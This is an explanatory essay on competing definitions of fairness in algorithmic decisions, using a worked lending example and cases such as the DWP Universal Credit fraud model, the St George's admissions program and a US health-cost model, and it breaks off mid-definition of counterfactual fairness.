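# Competing ideals of fairness in algorithmic decisions, and why choosing among them is a political judgement

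## Algorithmic decisions and the terms used to judge them

An algorithmic decision is a decision about a person based at least partly on a statistical prediction about them. For example, a bank may predict whether an applicant will repay a loan, or a welfare office may predict whether a claim is fraudulent. The organisation may act on the prediction automatically or give it to an employee who makes the final decision. People disagree about when such decisions are fair, partly because the word has more than one meaning. Binns (2017), in *Fairness in Machine Learning*, treats "fairness" as a placeholder for several views of what it takes to treat people as equals.

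### From past record to decision

Developers start from a goal. A bank wants profit, and a court may want to detain fewer people before trial without endangering the public. Data don't record these goals directly, so developers choose a recorded outcome to stand in for the goal, such as whether a borrower repaid a loan. They train the model to predict this outcome, which is called the label. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018), in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, warn that a label can fall well short of the goal. For example, a college that admits students on their predicted grades reduces the purposes of higher education to one number. Burrows (2026), in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, asks whether any screening device used in hiring measures what the job requires. Burrows chaired the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the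 federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law, until 2025.

Next the developers collect past cases in which they know the outcome. For a loan, each case holds facts about the borrower (income, employment, credit history) together with the label. A bank knows whether people repaid only if it lent to them, so the applicants it turned away are usually missing from the data. The records can also mismeasure the people they include. Mitchell and colleagues give the example of immigrant communities that historically borrowed and repaid informally, outside the banks that supply the data.

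A computer works out from these cases which combinations of facts went with repayment and which went with default. The resulting model uses a new applicant's details to produce a score, often a probability of repayment. A probability of 0.8 means that about 80 in 100 people with similar records would repay, if the model is accurate.

A score leads to a decision only once someone sets a threshold, the score at which the decision changes. Suppose a lender gains £100 when a borrower repays a loan and loses £300 when a borrower defaults. At a repayment probability of *p*, the lender's expected gain is 100*p* − 300(1 − *p*), which is above zero only when *p* exceeds 0.75. A lender interested only in profit would therefore approve applicants above 0.75 and refuse the rest. A lender with other aims or costs would set a different threshold.

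Somebody also chooses the options available in the final step, the decision. Most research on the subject assumes that a lender can only grant or refuse a loan. Mitchell and colleagues point out that it could also offer a longer loan at a lower rate, and that a court worried about missed hearings could send text-message reminders or pay for childcare. A fairness measure that compares how a lender distributes approvals and refusals cannot show that those were the right options.

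Universal Credit, the UK's main working-age benefit, provides an example of the same steps. New claimants who cannot wait for their first payment can ask for an advance. Since May 2022, the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has used a machine learning model to flag advance requests that may be fraudulent, according to the National Audit Office's *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error*. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, the official record of the tool, published in December 2025, describes a label drawn from the outcomes of past advances and a score that estimates the probability of fraud. An employee reviews the evidence for each high-risk request and decides whether to pay, without seeing the score or knowing that the model produced the referral. The department withholds the scale of use, the model's design and a description of its training data.

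### Where organisations use these predictions

Employers, lenders, welfare agencies and courts used predictions of this kind in 2025 and 2026, although surveys of "AI use" often count many other things too. SHRM, an American association for human-resources staff, surveyed 1,908 HR professionals in December 2025 and found that 27% of organisations used AI in recruiting. That figure covers tasks such as scheduling interviews as well as résumé screening and candidate matching, which SHRM (2026) lists among the common uses. The share that uses models to rank or reject applicants must be lower.

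The *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (Garvey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that 54% of surveyed financial firms used AI to model credit risk, a figure that appears to include pilots.

British welfare shows how much depends on how a system is described. The National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) counted one machine learning model in use at the DWP and four more in development or testing. In a written answer of 22 October 2026, printed in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), the department said that it does not use such models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". Four weeks later it was testing a model to choose which Universal Credit claims staff should review, according to International Business Times UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026). The department's answer is compatible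 with the test if a review does not count as a fraud investigation, but that distinction may not reassure a claimant who has to produce the paperwork.

American judges use risk scores when deciding whom to release before trial. Severson, Ferguson and Goldberg (2025), in *Scaling Pretrial Risk Assessment*, examined one such tool, the Public Safety Assessment, across New Mexico's judicial districts. The tool's developers studied cases from hundreds of US jurisdictions. *Criminal Justice Data Used to Develop the Public Safety Assessment* lists the three labels they chose: a missed court date, a new crime and a new violent crime. The scores inform the judge, who makes the decision.

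### A lender with two groups of applicants

A hypothetical lender illustrates the terms. It receives 1,000 applications from each of two groups, A and B, scores them all with one model and applies the same threshold to everyone. In group A, 600 people would repay a loan. The lender approves 600 applicants from the group, of whom 480 repay and 120 do not. It refuses the other 400, of whom 120 would have repaid and 280 would not. In group B, 300 people would repay. The lender approves 300, of whom 240 repay.

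| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct approvals (approved, repays) | 480 | 240 |
| Wrong approvals (approved, does not repay) | 120 | 60 |
| Wrong refusals (refused, would have repaid) | 120 | 60 |
| Correct refusals (refused, would not have repaid) | 280 | 640 |
| All applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The label here is "repaid the loan". The threshold is the score that separates the top two rows of the table from the two below them. Lowering it would move some people into the top rows, including both good borrowers and bad ones. The base rate is the share of a group that actually has the predicted trait, which is 60% in group A (600 of 1,000) and 30% in group B (300 of 1,000). It depends only on the applicants, so moving the threshold does not change it.

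The law restricts unequal treatment based on certain traits, such as sex or ethnicity, and people who share one of these traits form a protected group. The traits vary by country. Britain's Equality Act 2010 lists nine, including age, disability, race and sex. Many people belong to several protected groups, so comparing groups by one trait at a time can miss a harm that affects, for example, Black women but not Black men or white women.

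The two kinds of error hurt different people. A wrong refusal denies a reliable applicant a loan, while a wrong approval costs the lender money and may leave the borrower with a debt they cannot pay. In a fraud model, selection is a burden instead of a benefit. A wrongly selected claimant faces questions and delay, and a wrongly cleared one receives money they should not have.

No real lender could fill in the whole table. It would see the 480 and the 120 among its approved borrowers in group A, but it couldn't divide up the 400 people it refused, because nobody learns whether they would have repaid. The DWP handles the equivalent problem by sending its staff a random sample of advance requests that the model scored as low risk, mixed with an equal share of high-risk ones. A lender could do something similar by approving a few low-scoring applicants at random and accepting the losses.

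### Formal equality, substantive equality and political judgement

Formal equality means that an organisation applies the same rule to everyone, whatever their group or starting point. The invented lender holds every applicant to one threshold, so it meets this standard even though it approves twice as many people from group A.

A rule meets the standard of substantive equality if it reduces real disadvantage between groups. To judge the lender's single threshold by this standard, one would also have to know why fewer people in group B would repay, and whether the lender's approvals narrow or widen the gap between the groups.

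A political judgement is a choice between values that binds people who reasonably disagree about it. Because it binds them, it needs authority and public justification as well as expertise. People dispute whether choosing a fairness measure is a political judgement.

### Questions of fact and questions of value

How often the model is wrong about each group is a factual question. In the lender's case, it is wrong about 240 people in group A and 120 in group B. Which errors ought to be equal is a normative question, meaning one about what should be the case, and it cannot be answered from the table. For example, wrong refusals are twice as common in group A when counted per applicant, but equally common in both groups when counted per person who would have repaid. Both rates are correct, so someone has to decide which of them matters.

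A count of errors also treats them all as equivalent. Mitchell and colleagues object that refusing one person a loan for their education will probably affect their life quite differently from refusing another a similar sum for a holiday home. Even what goes into a record can depend on a value judgement. In the United States a bankruptcy disappears from a person's credit report after seven or ten years, depending on its type, less for the sake of accuracy than to limit how long a past failure counts against someone.

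The British advances model illustrates the difference between the two sorts of question. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), a fairness assessment for the year to March 2025, reports that the model referred requests from non-UK nationals at 2.27 times the rate for UK nationals. Staff then refused the referred requests at similar rates in both groups; the ratio was 0.97, and the difference from 1 could be due to chance. These are facts, but a "correct" referral here means only that an employee refused to pay.

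Whether the figures show unfairness depends on the test. Under what the department describes as the traditional test, every group should have the same likelihood of a given outcome, other things being equal. The figure of 2.27 counts against the model on that test, unless some other difference between the groups explains it. The model passes if the test is whether referrals are correct equally often in each group. The department adopted neither test and instead checks whether the two ratios move together, so that a group with more referrals also has a higher share of correct ones. The ratios for nationality did not move together, and the department committed to retraining the model while continuing to use it.

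The department's test is odd because the share of referrals that turn out correct is different from the prevalence of fraudulent requests in a group. Yet the department says that consistent ratios suggest a referral rate in line with that prevalence. Multiplying the two ratios (2.27 × 0.97) shows that requests the model referred and staff then refused were about 2.2 times as common among non-UK nationals, close to the ratio for referrals alone. On the department's own figures, then, referrals tracked detected fraud fairly well, but the test still marked them as inconsistent. Undetected fraud could change this finding in either direction.

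The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which oversees the rights of EU citizens living in the UK under the Brexit withdrawal agreement, looked instead at whether the model uses nationality. *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) reports that the IMA was satisfied, from departmental data it cannot publish, that nationality is not a risk factor. The IMA took no further action. If nationality is not an input, the 2.27 disparity must come from other features of the claims that are more common among non-UK nationals. Some people would regard that as a full answer to the charge of unfairness, and others would say it only explains how the disparity came about.

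Sometimes the choice of test makes no difference. The model referred requests from people aged 55 to 65 at 2.80 times the rate for those aged 35 to 44, and the referrals were correct only 0.58 times as often, so it fails all three of the tests that compare rates. Age was the only one of the nine protected characteristics the department could test, because too few of the referred claimants had answered its optional questions about the others. In the private sector, about two-thirds of the financial firms in the survey by Garvey and colleagues do not monitor their AI for bias.

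### The order of the choices

Binns argues that the hard choices between fairness measures must come before the technical work of detecting and correcting unfairness. In practice, a data scientist or the official overseeing one must first decide whether the model should copy past decisions at all. They must then choose a measure of fairness. Some measures conflict, and choosing between them means deciding which ideal of equality to put first. Any correction then leaves particular people worse off, and the law forbids some corrections and may require others. Somebody must have the authority to decide what the law leaves open. Amsterdam faced these choices with a welfare screening model that it designed and later cancelled.

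## Should a model copy past decisions?

An institution's own past decisions, such as whom an employer hired or a university admitted, are often the easiest data to train a model on. Developers usually judge such a model by how often it agrees with those decisions, so they count it as accurate even when it repeats the wrong ones. Since about 2008, researchers have argued that institutions should not simply reproduce their past decisions.

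### Discrimination-aware data mining

Computer scientists first studied the problem under the name "discrimination-aware data mining" (data mining is the search for patterns in large sets of records). *Observing and Recommending from a Social Web with Biases* (2016) lists a 2008 paper by Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini as apparently one of the first in the field. They wanted to find discrimination hidden in a record of decisions, and *Simultaneous Discrimination Prevention and Privacy Protection in Data Publishing and Mining* (2013) describes their method. A program extracts rules from the record, such as "refuse applicants from this district who have no savings", and ranks them by measures of discrimination based on the law.

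The search is difficult because each record contains many facts about a person, and discrimination may affect only people with a particular combination of them. A bank could approve men and women at the same rate overall and still refuse loans to women who want to start a business. Another method imitates tests in which similar people from different groups apply for the same job or flat. For each rejected member of a protected group, a program searches the past decisions for similar people inside and outside the group, then compares how the institution treated each set.

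Other researchers wanted to prevent discrimination as well as find it. Calders and Verwer measured it by subtracting one group's rate of favourable decisions from the other's. The invented lender approves 60% of group A and 30% of group B, so the difference is 0.3. Calders and Verwer, like many researchers after them, tried to bring this difference to zero. That goal makes sense only to someone who thinks the past decisions may have been wrong, or who wants the groups to have equal results even if the decisions were right.

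Some philosophers hold that discrimination is wrong because of the decision-maker's contempt or ill will. Software has neither, but Binns argues that people who hold this view can still object to a model trained on human judgements if those judgements came from discriminatory intent.

### What the label records

Before training a model, developers need to know what its label records. Some labels record a decision, such as "was hired", and others an outcome, such as "repaid the loan". A label can also stand in for something nobody measured. Courts want to know who will commit a crime, for example, but developers train pretrial models on arrests. Mitchell and colleagues point out that if the police are more likely to arrest people from one group for the same crimes, the group will appear more criminal in the data than it is.

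A model trained on past decisions inherits the faults of the people who made them. *A Blot on the Profession*, an editorial in the *British Medical Journal* (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988), describes a program of this kind that St George's Hospital Medical School in London used to choose which applicants to interview. Dr Franglen, a member of staff, wrote it to save work, and the school also hoped it would make selection more consistent. He studied how the staff made their choices and adjusted the program until, by 1979, its scores correlated 90–95% with the selection panel's grades. By 1982 it did all the initial selection. The application form did not ask about race, so the program inferred it from surname and place of birth. Women and applicants from ethnic minorities had a lower chance of an interview, regardless of their academic record.

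Two senior lecturers, Dr Burke and Dr Collier, reported the program to the Commission for Racial Equality in 1986. The commission found the school guilty of racial and sexual discrimination. As many as 60 of its 2,000 applicants each year may have missed an interview purely because of their sex or race. The school interviewed roughly 500 applicants a year, so 60 is equal to about one interview in eight.

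The commission chose not to serve a formal notice on the school, which cooperated with the inquiry, tried to contact people who might have suffered, and offered places to three applicants it had turned down. The commission recommended that staff who take part in computer-aided selection find out what the program contains. It also wanted a question about racial origin on the national application form, because nobody can tell whether a school is turning away minority applicants unless they know how many applied.

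The program succeeded by the standard its author had set, which was agreement with the panel. Lowry and Macpherson stress that it added no bias beyond what already existed. Comparing St George's with its competitors would not have exposed the problem either, because about 12% of St George's students had non-European names, against 5% at Westminster Medical School. Lowry and Macpherson found that comparison more worrying than reassuring.

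An outcome label avoids this problem, because a loan officer's dislike of a borrower does not show up as a missed payment. But discrimination can also affect outcomes. *The Long Road to Fairer Algorithms* (Kusner and Loftus, 2020) gives the example of a disabled person who finds it harder to repay a loan because employers discriminate against disabled people. The bank's record of the default would be accurate. Mitchell and colleagues use "societal bias" for accurate data about an objectionable world. Better measurement can correct only what they call "statistical bias", a mismatch between the data and the world.

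### A health model that predicted cost

Stand-ins can mislead even when they look sensible. US hospitals and insurers use commercial models to choose patients for care-management programmes, which offer people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined one widely used model in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*. They had access to its inputs, scores and label, which outside researchers rarely get.

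The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of risk for its programme and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th. The model used one year's insurance claims, but not race, to predict a patient's total medical costs in the following year.

The model predicted costs about equally well for both groups. Among the 5% of patients with the highest scores, Black patients went on to cost an average of $35,541 and White patients $34,059. But Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile of scores, they had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Among patients with the same number of conditions, Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several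 possible reasons, including poverty, poor access to transport, mistrust of the health system and doctors' attitudes. Because of this gap in spending, a model that predicted cost accurately was bound to understate how ill Black patients were.

To estimate the effect, the researchers simulated a fairer selection. They replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and White patients at the cut-off were equally ill. The Black share of automatically selected patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

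They also trained three models of their own, identical except for the label, and tested them on patients not used in training. Each row of the table describes the 3% of patients whom one model scored highest. "Avoidable" costs are those from emergency visits and hospital stays.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
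|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the Black share of the selected patients, but the group as a whole accounted for less of the total spending. Whether that is a loss depends on what the programme is for. Obermeyer and colleagues accept that cost was a reasonable choice for an organisation that wants to save money, although they cite evidence that these programmes do not reduce costs overall.

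The researchers took their results to the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. A new label that combined health with cost reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. In 2019 the researchers and the manufacturer were still working on a version for release. Even the health label is imperfect, since a patient who rarely sees a doctor may have unrecorded illnesses.

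### Whose outcomes are missing

Even a good outcome label covers only the people whose outcomes someone could observe. Courts, like lenders, have this problem, because they can't see whether a defendant they kept in jail would have missed a hearing or committed a new crime if released. Welfare offices mostly find fraud where they have looked for it, which matters for a city such as Amsterdam that trains a model on its earlier investigations.

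Mitchell and colleagues describe several ways to estimate how detained defendants would have behaved if released. Developers can assume that released and detained defendants with the same recorded facts would have behaved alike. This assumption fails if judges noticed something that the file omits. No judge ever released some kinds of defendant, so developers have no similar cases to compare them with. Developers can extend the pattern from released defendants to these people, but models often perform badly on people unlike those in their training data.

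Another option is to trust the past decisions and assume that every defendant whom judges never released would have committed a crime. Mitchell and colleagues consider this convenient but unlikely to be true. The assumption also turns an outcome label back into a decision label for everyone who was refused. Suppose the invented lender recorded every applicant it refused as a defaulter. The apparent base rate would fall from 60% to 48% in group A and from 30% to 24% in group B. The 180 reliable people it refused would be counted as defaulters, so a new model that refused them again would seem to be right.

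### Could the institution defend its record today?

A record can be accurate and complete and still be a poor basis for a decision. England's A-level results in 2020 are an example. The pandemic prevented students from sitting these exams, which largely determine university places. Ofqual, the exams regulator, designed an algorithm to assign grades because it wanted to stop teachers' predictions from inflating the results.

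*Bias Preservation in Machine Learning* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2021) explains that the algorithm based students' grades on the past distribution of grades at their school. A strong student at a school with weak past results could not get the high grade available to an equally strong student at a school with strong past results. If nobody at a school had recently earned the top grade, then under a strict version of this rule its best student in 2020 could not earn it either.

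The algorithm raised predicted grades at small private schools and lowered them at larger state schools, which have historically taught a larger share of Black, Asian and minority ethnic students. Poorer students also lost out disproportionately. After a public outcry, the authorities raised grades to match teachers' predictions.

Wachter and colleagues argue that the algorithm reproduced historical results, as its designers intended. Nobody could check an individual grade against a real exam result, because the exam never took place. The schools' past results were presumably correct and may have been a reasonable guide to how each school would do as a whole. But they were much harder to defend as a reason for marking down a particular student, who had no part in them.

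The replacement grades could also reflect past bias. Wachter and colleagues cite research that found racial and gender bias in teachers' assessments, and the change did not address why some schools had done badly in the past.

### Four responses to a flawed record

If the label is the problem, the simplest response is to change it. The health model's manufacturer could do this while keeping the same patients, inputs and training process. Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that biases of this kind can be fixed without new statistical techniques, but that producing a better label takes detailed knowledge of the field. A better label must also exist. St George's could have replaced its panel's grades with students' later results, for example, but only for the applicants it had admitted.

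Developers can instead keep the label and correct it. Deleting the protected trait is rarely enough. The health model did not use race, and the St George's program inferred it. Kusner and Loftus note that a defendant's number of previous offences can reflect racial bias in policing, so a developer who relies on deletion must either remove nearly all the data or keep biased data. They recommend a causal model, which maps how facts influence one another. A lender could use one to estimate how many disabled borrowers would have repaid if employers had not discriminated against them. But different causal maps can fit the same data equally well, so developers have to use experiments and expert knowledge to choose between them. A less ambitious correction is to reweight the training data so that some cases count for more.

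Collecting new data helps most when outcomes are missing. A lender can collect them by approving some applicants at random and bearing the losses itself, but if a court released defendants at random, the public would bear the harm. Experiments can also reveal bias in current decisions. Kusner and Loftus suggest sending health workers two patient profiles that differ only in a name associated with an ethnic group. They warn that such tests can underestimate discrimination, because few aspects of ethnicity are as easy to vary as a name. Collecting more data also doesn't remove societal bias, because the new cases come from the same society.

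The last option is to build no model. Kusner and Loftus see a warning sign when a trait such as ethnic origin influences nearly all the available information, or when earlier attempts to deal with a bias failed because people changed their behaviour to get round them. They doubt that predicting more accurately where crime will occur would solve many of the ethical problems of policing. But an institution that decides against a model usually goes on making its decisions as before.

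### Two assumptions about what data show

Whether a record needs correcting depends partly on what one believes about the people in it. The computer scientists Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian distinguish what an institution wants to know from what it can measure. A university might care about an applicant's potential, which nobody can observe, and use exam scores instead. It then has to assume something about how scores relate to potential.

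One assumption, called "what you see is what you get", is that the scores put people in roughly the right order. The other, "we're all equal", is that the groups have essentially the same potential, so a difference between their average scores must come from how society or the exam has treated them. Some people accept a weaker version, in which the groups may really differ by the time they apply, but for reasons outside their control that the university ought to disregard.

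Suppose applicants from one group score 70 on average and applicants from another score 60, with the same spread around each average. If the scores measure promise accurately, two applicants who score 65 are equally promising, and the university should apply one threshold to everyone. This satisfies individual fairness, which requires an organisation to treat people similarly if they are similar in ways relevant to the decision. If the groups are equally promising on average, the ten-point gap is a distortion. A score of 65 in the lower-scoring group is then equivalent to 75 in the other, and the university should compare applicants with their own group and admit the same proportion of each. This satisfies demographic parity, which requires an organisation to select every group at the same rate.

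Comparing people with their own group is unfair if the scores are sound, because it favours less promising applicants, while a single threshold is unfair if the scores are distorted, because it passes on the distortion. Friedler and her co-authors therefore want developers to state which assumption they are making. A developer who uses the data without examining them is already assuming that the scores are sound.

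Evidence can sometimes rule out both assumptions. In the health study, Obermeyer and colleagues compared costs with diagnoses and laboratory tests. "What you see is what you get" was false, because cost understated Black patients' needs. The assumption that the groups were equal was also false, because Black patients had an average of 1.90 active chronic conditions and White patients 1.20. Black patients made up about 12% of the sample but 17.7% of those the model selected automatically. Imposing demographic parity would therefore have reduced their share, even though they needed a larger one.

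Ignoring a difference between groups is not always justified, even when the difference is unjust. A lender may be sure that discrimination has made people in one group less able to repay. If it lends to them as though they were as able to repay as anyone else, some will end up with debts they can't pay, on top of the original injustice.

### Measures that preserve inequality and measures that change it

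Developers can also copy the past without meaning to, through the measure they use to test for fairness. Wachter and colleagues divide fairness measures into "bias preserving" and "bias transforming" ones, according to how they handle existing inequality. In a talk abstract published by the Toulouse School of Economics, Mittelstadt says that common measures often assume that existing inequalities are acceptable.

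A program that perfectly reproduced the St George's panel's decisions would make no errors when measured against them, whether for men or women, or for applicants with European or non-European names. It would therefore pass any measure that only checks whether the program is wrong equally often about each group. Loftus, Russell and colleagues (2018), in *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness*, observe that two widely used measures of this sort, equalised odds and calibration, do not explicitly forbid a model from preserving an existing bias. Demographic parity instead compares selection rates, regardless of whether the program agrees with the panel. If the panel interviewed men more often than women, a perfect copy would fail.

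For decisions about people, Wachter and colleagues recommend fairness measures that transform existing inequality. They argue that EU non-discrimination law aims at substantive equality, and that organisations using measures that preserve existing inequality may have to justify the disparities.

Their distinction is most useful when the label records a decision. When the label records something that the institution has good reason to care about and has measured well, a low error rate is accuracy, and calling it "preserving bias" is misleading. The health model passed a calibration test when Obermeyer and colleagues compared its scores with costs, but failed the same kind of test when they compared them with health. Both tests used the same measure, so the fault lay in using cost as the label.

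A measure that transforms inequality can still leave its causes in place. Wachter and colleagues distinguish equal results from a level playing field, where, for example, everyone has had access to a decent education. A university could admit equal proportions of two groups every year while the schools that prepared them remained as unequal as before. How much equality an institution owes people is a question for theories of equality, and anyone who chooses a measure assumes an answer to it.

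### The case for using the record

The simplest argument for copying past decisions is that the people who made them may have had good judgement. A loan officer with twenty years' experience may notice things about a business that no form records, and a developer who discards the officer's decisions loses that knowledge.

The health study offers a partial test of this defence. For most patients, the model's score was only advice, so doctors could use their own knowledge to correct it. Of the patients who enrolled in the programme, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have produced 18.3%, and Obermeyer and colleagues report that the difference was not statistically significant. The enrolled patients also had 3.3% of all active chronic conditions, against 3.4% under random choice. If the doctors were using expertise, it did not lead them to choose sicker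 patients than random choice would have. They may have used it to judge something else, such as who would benefit from the programme, and administrative rules also affected who enrolled.

A deeper objection is that anyone who departs from past decisions needs some idea of what better ones would look like, and people disagree about that. Fazelpour and Lipton (2020), in *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective*, argue that most work on fair models begins by imagining a just world and then tries to narrow the gap between that world and ours. The same gap can have many causes, and closing it without knowing the cause can make matters worse. Someone whose ideal is a society that ignores race might conclude that institutions should abandon race-conscious policies now, and so block attempts to repair the effects of past racism. An ideal also leaves open who has the duty to act. A lender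 may see the effects of bad schools in its data without being the right institution to remedy them.

Fazelpour and Lipton want decision-makers to start from a specific injustice, find out what causes it and ask who can change it, which is not an argument for copying the past. The health researchers did much the same. The programme was meant for the sick, so they could see, without a theory of a just society, that patients with the same score should be about equally ill. Copying past decisions is not neutral, because it assumes that they were good enough to repeat. England's exam grades are a harder case, since any replacement for the exams required a view of what each student would have achieved and how much their school should count.

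Finally, people correctly point out that the human process is biased too. This is a good reply to critics who compare a model with perfect fairness instead of with the staff it would replace. At St George's, the panel was already treating women and minority applicants unfairly before the program existed. The program may even have made the discrimination easier to prove, since investigators can examine a written rule more easily than a panel's habits.

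But the argument supports only a model that improves on the people it replaces. In a simulation by Obermeyer and colleagues, choosing the same number of patients by predicted health would have raised the Black share of the programme's enrolment from the actual 19.2% to 29.2%. The St George's program matched its panel's decisions almost exactly, so it could offer applicants little more than consistency.

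## What the main fairness measures require and which of them conflict

Developers with a defensible label still need a way to check whether the model treats people fairly. *The Possibility of Fairness* (Bell, Bynum and colleagues, 2023) notes that researchers have defined dozens of measures for this. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) traces the conflict between such measures to the 1960s and 1970s, when researchers proposed several definitions of a fair educational or employment test and showed that they could not all hold at once. Eight measures are enough to follow the present debate.

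### Leaving out the protected trait

The simplest rule is to keep the protected trait out of the model. If *x* stands for everything else on an applicant's record and *g* for their group, the score may depend on *x* alone:

score = f(*x*), not f(*x*, *g*)

This rule, often called "fairness through unawareness", stops an organisation from openly marking someone down for their sex or ethnicity. It does little more, because other facts can stand in for the trait, as surnames did at St George's. In *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, Ferrara (2026) points out a less obvious failure, in which a model favours a group on one feature and penalises it on another. The effects can cancel out in the totals even though people in that group still face a different test from everyone else.

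### Comparing rates between groups

Four of the measures compare rates calculated from the same four counts. For the invented lender, true positives (TP) are correct approvals, false positives (FP) are wrong approvals, false negatives (FN) are wrong refusals, and true negatives (TN) are correct refusals. N is the number of people in the group.

| Rate | Formula | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
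| Base rate | (TP + FN) / N | 600/1,000 = 60% | 300/1,000 = 30% |
| Selection rate | (TP + FP) / N | 600/1,000 = 60% | 300/1,000 = 30% |
| True positive rate | TP / (TP + FN) | 480/600 = 80% | 240/300 = 80% |
| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 120/400 = 30% | 60/700 = 8.6% |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 480/600 = 80% | 240/300 = 80% |
| False positive share | FP / N | 120/1,000 = 12% | 60/1,000 = 6% |

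Demographic parity requires the same selection rate in every group:

P(selected | group A) = P(selected | group B)

Demographic parity protects a group's share of a benefit or limits its share of a burden, such as fraud checks. The lender fails this measure because it approves 60% of one group and 30% of the other. Demographic parity ignores whether decisions were correct, so an organisation can calculate it without knowing any outcomes. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) gives this as the reason many legal and professional frameworks have adopted it. The measure also ignores which members of a group are selected. In *Fairness Through Awareness*, Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) object that a model can satisfy it and still be blatantly unfair to individuals. The lender could approve the same share of each group, but choose carefully among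 applicants from group A and draw lots in group B.

Equal opportunity requires the same true positive rate:

P(selected | would repay, group A) = P(selected | would repay, group B)

One fairness measure requires that reliable borrowers have the same chance of a loan whatever their group. A lender that approves 80% of reliable borrowers in each group meets it. *Equalizing Financial Impact in Supervised Learning* (2018) treats this as a meaningful guarantee where wrong refusals are more worrying than wrong approvals.

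Equalised odds adds a second condition, the same false positive rate:

P(selected | would default, group A) = P(selected | would default, group B)

The extra condition in equalised odds is that people who lack the predicted trait have the same chance of being wrongly selected, whichever group they belong to. This matters most when selection is a burden, as in a fraud investigation. The lender fails this condition because an applicant who would default is 3.5 times as likely to get a loan in group A as in group B. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) introduced equalised odds in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, partly because it suits developers who want accuracy. A perfect model always satisfies it, while a model that works well only for the majority does not.

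The false positive share uses the same wrong approvals but divides them by everyone in the group. By this measure, wrong approvals are twice as common in group A, rather than 3.5 times as common. A published "false positive" figure with no stated denominator could be either measure.

Predictive parity requires the same precision:

P(would repay | selected, group A) = P(would repay | selected, group B)

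This measure makes selection equally strong evidence about a person in every group, so nobody has a statistical reason to discount an approval, or take a fraud flag more seriously, because of the person's group. The lender passes, because 80% of the people it approved in each group repaid. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (Benger and Ligett, 2026) uses a stricter definition, which also requires the share of people with the predicted trait to be the same in every group among those not selected. The lender fails this version, because 30% of the people it refused in group A would have repaid (120 of 400), compared with 8.6% in group B (60 of 700).

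A lender does not learn whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, so it can calculate the selection rate and the precision from its records, but not the true or false positive rate. An organisation that checks only what its existing records allow will therefore tend to check demographic parity and predictive parity, whether or not they suit the decision.

### Calibrated scores

Calibration within groups applies to the score, before anyone sets a threshold. Among people with a given score, the share who turn out to have the predicted trait must equal that score in every group:

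P(would repay | score = *s*, group *g*) = *s*, for every score *s* and group *g*

Calibration protects people from a score that means something different for their group than for everyone else. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) argue in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* that if 0.8 means an 80% chance of repayment in one group and 60% in another, a loan officer has a clear incentive to treat applicants with the same score differently. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, uses a looser definition that requires only that people with the same score have the predicted outcome equally often in each group, which is convenient for tools that score people from 1 to 10.

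A calibrated score does not guarantee predictive parity once someone applies a threshold, because the mix of scores above the threshold can differ between groups. Suppose everyone a lender approves scores either 0.9 or 0.8, and both scores are accurate in both groups. If 90% of the approved applicants in one group score 0.9, the precision for that group is 89%. If only 10% do in the other group, its precision is 81%.

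### Comparing individuals

Individual fairness compares people instead of groups. Dwork and colleagues turned the principle of treating similar people similarly into a condition on every pair of people *x* and *y*:

D(M(*x*), M(*y*)) ≤ d(*x*, *y*)

Here d(*x*, *y*) measures, from 0 to 1, how different the two people are for the purpose of the decision. M(*x*) is the model's set of probabilities for each possible decision about *x*, and D measures how far apart two such sets are. If two applicants differ by 0.05, their chances of approval may differ by at most five percentage points. The condition limits how much worse the model can treat one person than a similar person, even when both belong to the same group.

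Taken literally, the condition rules out some ordinary practices. Applicants who score 0.749 and 0.751 are nearly identical by score, yet a lender with a threshold of 0.75 is certain to refuse the first and approve the second. If similarity is measured by score, the lender would have to use a lottery in which the chance of approval rises no faster than the score. A single threshold for everyone is fair to individuals only in the looser sense that applicants with the same score always get the same decision.

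The harder problem is who decides how different two people are. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) suggests comparing job applicants by education and job experience, but employers could disagree about whether to count a career break or a university's reputation. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues, 2026) relates this to the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's remark that the rule "treat like cases alike" is empty until someone settles which likenesses are relevant, and adds that people rarely agree enough to settle that question.

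Counterfactual fairness compares a person with an imagined version of themselves. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, call a decision fair to someone if it would have been the same had they belonged to a different demographic group. For a person with record *x* and trait *a*, and any other value *a′* of the trait:

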